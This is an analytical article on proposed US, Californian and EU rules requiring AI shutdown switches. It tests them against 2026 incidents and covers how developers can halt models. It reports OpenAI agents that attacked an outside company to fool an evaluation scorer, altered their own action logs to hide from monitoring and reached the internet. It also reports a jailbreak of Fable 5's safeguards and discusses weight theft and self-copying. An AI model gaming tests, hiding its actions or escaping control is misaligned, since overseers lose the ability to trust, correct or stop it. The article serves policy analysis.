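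After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order action "proportionate" to the incident, up to and including a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (operating records), notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress.

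A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the order came at noon on a Monday, the company would have to petition by noon on Wednesday and could wait until the following Monday for an answer. If none came by then, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill would therefore let the government stop a commercial service before resolving the company's objections. That is defensible in a real emergency, but with grounds this loose, it gives the secretary a lot of power over a business.

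The secretary could fine a company without the required controls up to $2 million a day. Over a year that comes to $730 million, more than the revenue that brings a company under the bill. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or $500 million in 25 days. The secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine. He would also have to consider the company's good faith, its past violations and whether it had reported the problem itself.

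However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This leniency is ordinary for most paperwork and software faults, but for a shutdown switch it could mean that a company discovers during an emergency that its switch has failed, repairs it three weeks later, and faces no penalty. A requirement to test the switch in advance would make the leniency easier to accept.

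### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California came close to enacting a shutdown rule two years earlier. SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million, with a lower threshold for developers who substantially retrained such a model. Unlike the House bill, it set no minimum revenue for developers and specified that training costs be calculated using computing prices at the start of training.

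Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. The control condition was a concession to developers of downloadable models, who had objected that they could not recall copies they no longer held. Developers also had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would order a shutdown. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training or operation of such a model.

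SB 1047 was therefore stricter than the House bill in that its duty started before a model existed and did not depend on anyone selling it. It was milder in that the developer decided when to use the switch, as under Kennedy's bill, although the attorney general could sue and a court could order a company to act. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the first penalty could be up to $10 million, which the House bill's ordinary fine could reach in five days.

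Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the House bill, which has both a size threshold and a revenue threshold. California's later law on advanced models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but Wiener left out the shutdown duty.

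### The European Union's "stop" button

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes almost the opposite approach. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined mostly by how a system is used. Even software that was cheap to build can be high-risk if it ranks job applicants, scores exam papers, assesses creditworthiness or helps run a power grid. Being powerful does not by itself put a general-purpose model in that category, even a very expensive one.

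Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the person in charge must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". With a hiring tool, for example, a recruiter might halt the automatic screening and go through the applications by hand. The button is for the organisation using the system, whereas the American proposals apply to the company that makes the model or runs it for others. Pressing the button would stop one employer's hiring tool but leave the underlying model running for everyone else.

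The words "safe state" are a useful addition because they require the designer to work out in advance how to halt the system safely. Cutting the power to software that balances an electricity grid, for example, could be dangerous. SB 1047 and the House bill address the same problem by requiring someone to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause. Kennedy's remarks don't show whether his bill addressed it.

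Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Once it applies, a provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Another part of the same law contains the closest European equivalent to the House bill's emergency power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, and to fine a provider that refuses. This can keep a model away from European customers, but it is less suited to stopping a model that is out of control inside a company's own computers in California.

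| Rule | Who has the duty | What must be possible | Who decides to stop | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Sellers of "advanced" models; definition unknown | Shutting the model down; details unknown | The company | Unknown | Paul's objection blocked passage on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Companies with $500 million in revenue from systems that took over $100 million of computing | Stopping inference, ending access, suspending users, shutdown | The company, or the homeland security secretary after an incident | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 |
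| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million, and large computing clusters | Prompt full shutdown, including of training | The developer, subject to the courts | 10% of training computing cost; 30% for later violations | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly by use | Human intervention and a halt in a safe state | The person overseeing the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law since 2024; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

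### Applying the two federal bills to the July incident

Suppose that both federal bills had already been law, with any necessary rules in place, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Kennedy's bill would almost certainly have applied to OpenAI, which sells advanced models in the United States. It is less clear whether it would have covered both models in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but OpenAI never meant to release the other model, and a duty that begins when a company sells a model may not cover one it keeps for itself. Either way, OpenAI already had a switch and could decide when to use it. Going by Kennedy's description of the bill, the company would have complied fully and the attack would still have happened.

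OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year from hosted models and would be a covered company under the House bill. GPT-5.6 Sol very likely cost enough to train to meet the bill's threshold, and the research model probably did too. The research model had no outside users, but once a company meets the bill's conditions, it must be able to stop any covered system "of such covered entity", which seems to include internal ones. OpenAI had that ability, so it would not have faced the $2 million daily fine.

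The harder issue is whether the attack was a covered incident. It would qualify on two grounds, because some of OpenAI's agents altered the logs of their own actions, which looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and hundreds pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. No one died, the damage was nowhere near $100 million, and OpenAI did not report that its agents resisted the shutdown.

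The exclusion for testing could undo all of this. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". An evaluation made up of set tasks is structured testing by any ordinary meaning. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking the test throughout, since they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer.

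The government could reply that the exclusion stopped protecting OpenAI when its agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment" that simulates real conditions, and a real company's servers are neither controlled nor simulated. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's fits the wording at least as well, and a company facing a shutdown order or a fine would certainly use it.

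If the government won that argument, the reporting duty would have been the bill's most useful provision. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within the 15-day limit. But in late May, a team at the company had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. If that was a loss-of-control scenario, and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report might have led OpenAI's managers to look into the message board, or brought in CISA. But the managers might also have seen nothing to report.

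An emergency order would have added less, because the secretary could issue one only after determining that an incident had occurred, and OpenAI was already stopping the agents by the time anyone outside the company knew whose they were.

The summer's other break-ins also happened during tests, so a bill that excludes all structured testing might not have covered any of them.

Some exclusion is necessary because developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors or resisting shutdown in order to study the behaviour, and they shouldn't have to file a federal report each time they succeed. SB 53 handles a similar problem with narrower wording. Its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would attack an uninvolved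 company or alter their logs. The House bill would cover the July attack fairly clearly if it used similar wording or added a sentence to include any test that affects outside systems.

The draft's date may explain why the sponsors did not write it that way. The posted text is stamped 13 July 2026, the last day of the break-in at Hugging Face and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Lieu's office presented the bill as addressing the attack, but Lieu and his staff appear to have finished this text before they could have known about it.

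Lieu's office cited a second case, the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, but the bill fits that one poorly too. According to Roll Call, Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5, that got it to find security weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lieu's office called this an "awkward" use of export law and argued for clear authority instead. But a model that follows a user's instructions after the user gets past its safeguards has not sabotaged a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. The government could argue that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic never intended, but that stretches the idea of losing control of a model to include a customer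 misusing it. Without that argument, there would have been no covered incident, and the homeland security secretary could not have ordered Anthropic to do anything.

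## What did Kennedy and Paul argue, and do their arguments hold?

Kennedy and Paul were closer on the danger than headlines about their clash suggested. Paul responded to the request by proposing a committee on superintelligence, which suggests he didn't think the risk was imaginary. They disagreed about whether Congress knew enough to impose a duty, whom it would apply to, and whether one evening was long enough to decide. Most of what they said on the floor comes from The Express Tribune's account, so parts of both arguments are available only in paraphrase.

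### Kennedy's case for acting at once

Kennedy began with recursive self-improvement, which could produce new models faster than people can examine them. A company might then end up running a model it no longer understands well enough to control. Kennedy said there was a real risk "of one of these models becoming the Terminator", according to a Politico report that Mark (2026) reproduced in *AI kill switch bill is dead*.

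He did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive law against that risk soon. "We are not going to get up off our ice-cold lazy butts," he said, and he presented his bill as a stopgap. He had good grounds for pessimism. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* had described the obstacles to a broader measure, the Great American AI Act, while New York and Illinois went ahead with their own AI rules.

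He also argued that his bill would require little of companies. He wanted to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety", and the companies would keep control of the switch. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he proposed no licence, no inspection and no limit on what a company could build.

Together, these points make a better case than the Terminator line suggests. A company has to build a switch before it needs one, so if the switch is cheap, even a small chance of needing it justifies building it. Kennedy therefore did not have to show that a runaway model was likely. Factory owners accept the same reasoning for the emergency stops on their machines, though most are never used in an emergency.

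Kennedy's remedy is poorly suited to his worst case, because a model beyond human control might already have copied itself elsewhere or interfered with the switch. The films don't support his remedy either, because in *Terminator 2* the operators try to turn the machine off and it responds by starting a nuclear war. A required switch would be more useful against lesser failures, in which a model does damage but its developer can still stop it. Kennedy could have defended the bill on that basis without claiming to know that the worst case was real.

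### Paul's case and the committee he offered

Paul mainly argued that Congress should understand AI better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could affect systems throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked.

The next day he added that regulating something so pervasive would require hearing from people in the industry and debating how to structure the regulation, Fox News reported. His argument would be stronger if it started from the fact that agencies and courts apply the words of a statute, whatever its sponsor said on the floor. If those words are vague, a careful company assumes that the law covers it. A large developer can pay lawyers to work out whether it does, but a small one may drop the product. A rule aimed at a handful of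 AI companies could then hold back many others that pose no comparable danger.

Paul had not always taken the industry's side. In June 2025 he joined two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley, in asking Thune to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to PYMNTS (2025). Days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Paul's position in 2026 was therefore compatible with some regulation of AI, as long as the federal government did not rush to impose it nationwide.

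As a counter-offer, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Reports of the exchange do not give the committee's size, its deadline, or whether it could compel witnesses and draft a bill. A committee with six months and the power to write legislation could have led to a law, but one with no deadline would probably have given senators a reason to put off every other AI bill until it reported.

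Kennedy may have given up too much by refusing the offer because of the delay. He had almost no chance of passing the bill that night, and a committee would not have stopped him from requesting its passage again the following week. Still, his worry about delay was reasonable, since a colleague who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could have used the committee as an excuse for years.

The proposed study of superintelligence would not settle whether a shutdown law should cover the ordinary products Paul was worried about, such as prescribing software. A clear definition of who must have a switch would help more. Paul also did not need Kennedy's agreement to start studying the subject. He had chaired the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee since January 2025, and a chairman can call hearings and invite AI companies to testify without asking the full Senate.

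### Would the duty reach a doctor's software?

Kennedy said the duty would fall on anyone who sells an advanced AI model. Suppose a developer such as OpenAI sells access to its model, a health software company builds a prescribing tool on top of it, and a clinic buys the tool. The developer clearly sells an advanced model, but the clinic doesn't sell any model, so the doctors in Paul's example would not have to build anything.

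It is less clear whether the bill would cover the software company in the middle. The company sells a product that depends on an advanced model, and a broad definition of "sell" could include that. Kennedy's sentence most naturally excludes the company, because its customers are buying a prescribing tool and it doesn't control the underlying model. But a sentence from a floor speech is a poor guide to how a court would read the bill.

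Paul's example is stronger if the software company downloads a model's weights, adapts the model for medicine and runs it on its own servers. The original developer could not stop that copy. Only the software company could have a working switch, and a sensible law might well require one if the model counts as advanced. The company could probably comply cheaply by being ready to turn off its servers. The cost would rise if the law also required tests, paperwork or outside audits, and Kennedy did not say in his remarks whether it would.

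The bill would not cover many prescribing tools. A program that checks a new prescription against a list of dangerous drug combinations is not an advanced general-purpose model, even if its maker advertises it as AI. The Food and Drug Administration also regulates some medical software as a device, so doctors' tools are a less convincing example of an area where Congress would have no existing rules to build on.

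How well Paul's objections hold depends on a bill's drafting, and his worry about search engines fits the House bill better than his worry about doctors. The bill extends to companies that operate a larger system with a covered model inside it, which on its face includes a prescribing tool. But its revenue condition would exclude a health software company that earned $40 million a year, and probably most other such companies. Google would very likely meet the condition, and its search engine uses Gemini models to write some of its answers. Even then, Google would need to be able to stop the model, but its ordinary search results could continue without it.

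Doctors would face a more serious problem if a developer used its own switch to shut down a model in an emergency. Every prescribing tool built on that model could stop working at once, and clinics would need a fallback, such as a pharmacist checking by hand. Paul's question about who must build a switch does not cover this risk.

One sentence limiting the duty to companies that train advanced models or run them for others could have dealt with much of Paul's objection. Paul instead used his modification to replace the bill with a study, which suggests that the broad wording was not his main objection. But adding that limit would have meant negotiating a definition on the floor in a few minutes, which is the kind of lawmaking he was complaining about.

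### Regulating an industry in one evening

Paul had the better argument on procedure. No engineer had testified about what a workable switch would involve, and no hospital had explained what would happen if a model it used was shut down. Witnesses are good at finding mistakes like the House bill's exemption for testing, which might exclude the attack its sponsors cited.

Kennedy's defence is that a senator may wait indefinitely for an orderly process that nobody intends to start. His request did not abuse the rules, since any other senator could block it, as Paul did.

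The Senate has regulated technology companies by unanimous consent before. In February 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act that way, and Paul did not object. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. But senators had had eight months to read that bill, and the Commerce Committee had approved an earlier version. The case supports the view that unanimous consent can be a fair way to pass a national rule senators have already worked on, but a bad way to start work on one.

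The haste doesn't count against what Kennedy's bill would have done, because even a good bill can be rushed, and sending it to a committee would fix that. If haste were Paul's only objection, he would probably support a shutdown duty that had been through hearings, or at least be open to one.

Paul's record on the Kids Online Safety Act gives some reason for doubt. Congress had debated versions of that bill since 2022, and the Senate passed one in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, with Paul voting against it. When supporters tried to fast-track the bill in October 2026, he blocked them, as Charles reported. Years of debate had not changed his mind, because he also saw the bill as a threat to free speech. He could sincerely object to both the procedure and the substance of the AI bill too. But a hearing would address only the procedural complaint, so Kennedy had little reason to think it would win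 Paul's vote.

### What earlier study had produced

Kennedy's complaint about "another" study was fair. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman suggested an agency to license the most capable models, safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. More than three years later, Congress had enacted none of these.

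Four months after that hearing, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the majority leader, began a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg were among the guests at the first forum, on 13 September 2023, almost exactly three years before Kennedy's request. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that they had all raised a hand.

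There were nine forums that autumn, with more than 150 participants. The eighth, on 6 December, covered the alignment of AI systems with human intentions and "doomsday scenarios". Paul proposed a similar remit for his committee, although the forums were private and could not vote on a bill. Hawley objected at the time to letting the heads of the companies advise senators in private.

The four organisers' policy roadmap, published in May 2024, set a spending target that had little effect and otherwise mostly listed subjects for the Senate's existing committees to consider. After Paul's objection, Fox News noted that Congress had still not passed legislation to put guardrails on AI development. That is accurate for development specifically, since the Take It Down Act addresses one harmful use of AI and does not restrict what developers build.

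The House did its own study of AI in 2024, when a bipartisan task force led by Obernolte and Lieu spent most of the year on the subject. Its report that December made 89 recommendations. Although the two men had heard the same witnesses, by September 2026 they backed different legislative proposals. Lieu supported the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte supported his plan with Trahan.

The industry had certainly been heard on AI regulation in general. It had also argued over an actual shutdown duty in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. OpenAI opposed that bill and said the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Senators could have learned a lot from that record quickly, but Paul was right that they had not heard the companies' views on Kennedy's particular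 wording.

A study can lead to law. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and received its final report in 2021. It put a number of the commission's recommendations into the defence bill, which passes every year. The commission supplied draft legislative language, which was more usable than anything the Insight Forums produced because members did not have to turn general advice into a bill themselves.

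Paul's committee could have followed the commission's example if it had been given a deadline, the power to draft legislation, and a bill that was going to pass anyway and could carry its proposals. Without those, it would most likely have produced another list of recommendations. Congress failed to act because its members disagreed, its leaders had other priorities and the White House did not want a law. The history doesn't show that study caused the delay, and the same obstacles would have remained with or without a committee.

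### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad rule

Kennedy's argument for urgency was weaker than it looked that night. The same Wednesday, Johnson cancelled the House's Thursday votes and sent members home until after the November elections, CBS News reported. Even if the Senate had passed Kennedy's bill that evening, the House would almost certainly not have voted on it for more than six weeks. Senators could have held a hearing during that time without delaying the law.

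The expected cost of a two-year delay for a full study would depend on the chance of an emergency during the delay, the chance that the law would have helped, and the damage it would have prevented. As a made-up example, a one in 1,000 chance of an emergency, a 5% chance that the law would have helped, and $1 trillion in preventable damage multiply to an expected cost of $50 million. If the law had a 50% chance of helping, the expected cost would be $500 million.

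The rule's cost depends on which companies it covers. Ten large developers that already had a switch might spend very little to comply. But if vague wording brought in 1,000 smaller companies and each spent $100,000 on lawyers and engineers, the total would be $100 million. That is twice the expected benefit under the first set of numbers, though the rule would still be worthwhile under the second.

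The numbers are illustrative, but they help show where Kennedy and Paul disagreed. Kennedy talked about the size of the disaster, and Paul about the number of businesses the rule might affect. In their surviving remarks, neither said much about how likely the law was to help, which depends on details such as testing and enforcement.

Some people would reject the calculation because it puts a price on a catastrophe that might kill everyone. If the possible loss is that large, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify almost any ordinary cost. This argument supports Kennedy's position, but someone who fully accepted it would have reason to prefer stronger measures, such as Sanders's ban on superintelligence or at least inspections, to a duty that left the decision with the companies.

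Kennedy's supporters could also argue that Congress can amend a flawed law, while nobody may be able to recall a model that has escaped. The concern about escaped models is serious, but the argument is too optimistic about how readily Congress amends laws. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 still gives weaker protection to emails stored for more than 180 days, a rule written when few people kept email that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to fix it, but the Senate never passed the change.

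Kennedy justified a quick, narrow bill by saying that Congress would not get around to a better one. If he was right, Congress was also unlikely to come back and fix any mistakes in his, so the stopgap would have to be good enough to last for decades. That would be a reason to spend a few weeks on the definition, the testing requirement and the penalties before passing it.

Paul wanted Congress to understand AI before acting, but AI changes faster than Congress studies it. A committee that finished in 2028 would report partly on models that companies had already replaced. If lawmakers are ever to act, they will have to do so with incomplete knowledge. Paul also did not say what Congress would need to learn before he would consider a shutdown duty, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted to delay the duty or reject it.

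A compromise that neither senator proposed would probably have been better. The Senate could have held a hearing first and set a fixed date to vote on a narrow duty for the companies that train or run the most capable models.

### How others reacted

Much of the Republican reaction matched Kennedy's remark that his caucus had no appetite for acting. In *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, published on the conservative site RedState, Lower (2026) reported that Republican leaders regarded the fearmongering about AI as a political hoax and urged calm and dialogue. Her headline also described "a happy consensus among Republicans". The party's leaders may well have agreed with one another, but its senators did not. That week, one Republican senator demanded a shutdown law, another had his own safety bill, and a third offered a committee on superintelligence.

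Commentators who backed Paul had arguments besides the claim that the alarm was a hoax. In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, published on Townhall, another conservative site, Bolt (2026) wrote that Paul was right to object and stressed the need to understand AI regulation better. One can agree and still think the risk is real.

Opposition to shutdown switches themselves had appeared earlier, in response to the House bill. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece of 29 July, imagined a rogue AI that had disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The piece treated such scenarios as science fiction that had inspired the push for a switch. Its example does show that a switch is not enough if the people who need it cannot reach it, but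 that is also an argument for a stricter law requiring a switch that the model cannot access.

In July, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office that no law guaranteed that the companies building the most powerful models could shut them down. This is probably the best reply to the argument that companies already have shutdown switches. Companies have these switches by choice, and a company under pressure to cut costs or keep a service running could stop maintaining them. Steinhauser's point applies to Kennedy's bill as much as to Lieu's.

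Their support for the House bill doesn't fully extend to Kennedy's, however. Steinhauser and Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the government's power to order a shutdown, and the latter compared the House bill to keeping "a foot ready at the brake". Kennedy would have left the decision to shut down to the companies. A group that backed the House bill might have seen his version as a useful start, or as a weak substitute that would let Congress feel it had dealt with the problem.

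The AI companies' position on Kennedy's bill is also unclear. The Express Tribune's account of the exchange quotes no one from the companies or the White House. The company heads called for a slowdown and Trump dismissed limits on AI before the request, so they were not responding to this bill.

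## Could a company shut down an advanced model in an emergency?

A developer can stop every copy of a model that runs on computers it controls, probably within hours and perhaps within minutes, but it cannot stop copies on other people's machines. The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off all customers from its two most advanced models about four hours after a US government order.

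### What a shutdown has to stop

A trained model is a set of very large files that hold its weights. The files do nothing until a company loads them into the memory of specialised chips in servers. Software on the servers then does the arithmetic that turns a request into an answer, which is called inference. A popular model needs many groups of servers, each with its own full copy of the weights. A gateway between the customers and the servers checks each customer's account and passes the request to servers with spare capacity.

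An AI agent also relies on software that gives the model a task, carries out the model's commands, such as running a program or editing a file, and sends back the results so that the model can choose its next step. That software often runs on a customer's laptop or inside a customer's network, where the developer has no control.

A developer can step in at several points:

- **User access.** Closing the gateway is the quickest step and the easiest to reverse. The model stays loaded on the servers, and the developer's own staff may still reach it another way.
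- **Inference.** Stopping the software on the servers halts the model for everyone, including staff, provided the developer finds every group of servers that runs it.
- **Agents.** An agent cannot choose another step once its model stops answering, but a program it has already started keeps running. Switching off Mythos 5 during its test would not have removed the malicious software it had uploaded to a public library.
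- **Weights.** Deleting the files, or encrypting them and locking away the key, prevents a restart. Developers have good reason to prefer encryption, because training the model again could cost more than $100 million.

A model still in training may have no users at all, so closing the gateway would not affect it.

### Where the copies are

A company can most easily stop a model that runs only in its own data centres. It holds every copy of the weights and runs every server, so it needs nobody else's permission or help. Unreleased research models come closest to this. A shutdown switch is still useless if nobody knows there is a reason to use it, as at OpenAI in early July. It could also fail if the shutdown command ran through machines the model controlled, such as the research cluster that OpenAI's agents got into. A switch that cuts the power or network from outside, using passwords the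 model cannot reach, is much safer.

Most customers, though, can get an advanced model without going to the developer. Anthropic offers Claude directly and also through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Where a cloud company runs the servers or manages the accounts, the developer partly depends on that company to cut off access. In June, AWS told its customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon cooperated, and a cloud company normally would. But the developer has to reach someone at each company, at night if necessary, and the model keeps running until the last of them has acted.

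Resellers are less of a problem. Netlify, a web host, passes its customers' requests on to various AI models. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests to Anthropic's withdrawn model through Netlify were failing, and that Netlify posted a notice about it at 4:25 a.m. Eastern time, eleven hours after the government's order. Netlify had no copy of the model, so the shutdown took effect there without Netlify doing anything.

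If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can close its own service and remove its own download page, but it cannot recall existing copies. People who have a copy can modify it, remove its safeguards and share it. The developer could withdraw the licence, but this would stop only people who comply. The largest models need several expensive chips to run, so many users rent machines from cloud companies, which could agree to refuse a particular model. These companies would first have to recognise the model on machines that their customers treat as private, and even a little extra training changes the weights, so the files would no longer match the original. An emergency shutdown would require persuading many companies and individuals, and it would never be complete.

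Stolen weights are worse still, because the developer does not know who has them and may not know they were stolen. It can close the security hole to protect the next model, but it cannot shut down the stolen copy, so almost everything depends on preventing the theft. Large files take time to copy, and limiting outgoing traffic makes this slower. One terabyte of weights, for example, takes a little over two hours to copy out at a gigabit per second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than nine days, which leaves far more time to detect the theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

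If a model copied its own weights to rented computers, its developer would be in the same position as if the weights had been stolen, so a law aimed at that danger would have to address security as well as shutdown mechanisms.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Thursday night Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

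A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source familiar with Anthropic also described the 90-minute demand to Fortune (2026). The models were still available when the deadline passed. A formal order followed that afternoon, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

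The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Steptoe explained that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

Several records show how long that took. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) copies the entry from the company's status page, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the time of the AWS notice.

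| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, according to its source | – |
| 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page records the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable 5, according to Axios | About 4 hours 40 minutes |

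The status page entry gives the time as 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone. This is almost certainly Coordinated Universal Time, because the Associated Press was already reporting at 10:29 p.m. Eastern that the models were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). None of these records shows exactly when the last request failed.

Four hours is probably well above the technical minimum, because Anthropic also had to read a legal order, work out that it could not comply by cutting off only some users, argue with officials and contact its cloud partners. A company that had rehearsed could do it faster. But conditions were also favourable, since Anthropic had been discussing a withdrawal since the morning and the models did nothing to prevent it. Four hours could be too long in a real emergency, given that the software Mythos 5 uploaded in its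 test had run on 15 real systems within about an hour.

The withdrawal also tested only part of a full shutdown. The order required Anthropic to end foreign nationals' access, but the company ended access for all customers. The order did not require it to stop running the models internally for American staff or to destroy the weights. Because Anthropic still had the weights, it could restore access quickly.

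The longer delay that Friday, more than four hours between the government's 1 p.m. call and the order, came from disagreement. Anthropic could have used its switch during that time but chose not to, because it did not believe there was an emergency. It may well have been right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 took away very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

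But a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Whoever was right, the case shows a weakness in leaving the decision to companies, as Kennedy proposed, because a company can have a working switch and still disagree that it should be used. The House bill relies on a government order instead, but officials can order a shutdown on thin evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

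The models came back in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, but the cloud companies' customers had to wait longer.

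### What a shutdown costs the people who use the model

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that Alistair Carns, a British member of Parliament, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research non-profit, told Willing that the restriction could have serious consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. Neither Carns nor Kadhim gave an example of an essential service that had failed.

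That is not surprising, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's older models stayed available. The June withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive it would be to switch off a model that a hospital had used for a year to summarise records and flag dangerous prescriptions. Staff might have forgotten the manual procedure, or the hospital might no longer employ enough people to carry it out. If the emergency affected all of a developer's models, customers would also have no older version to use instead.

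Government agencies and ordinary firms face the same problem. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A customer that could show who its users were might have kept some access under a narrower arrangement.

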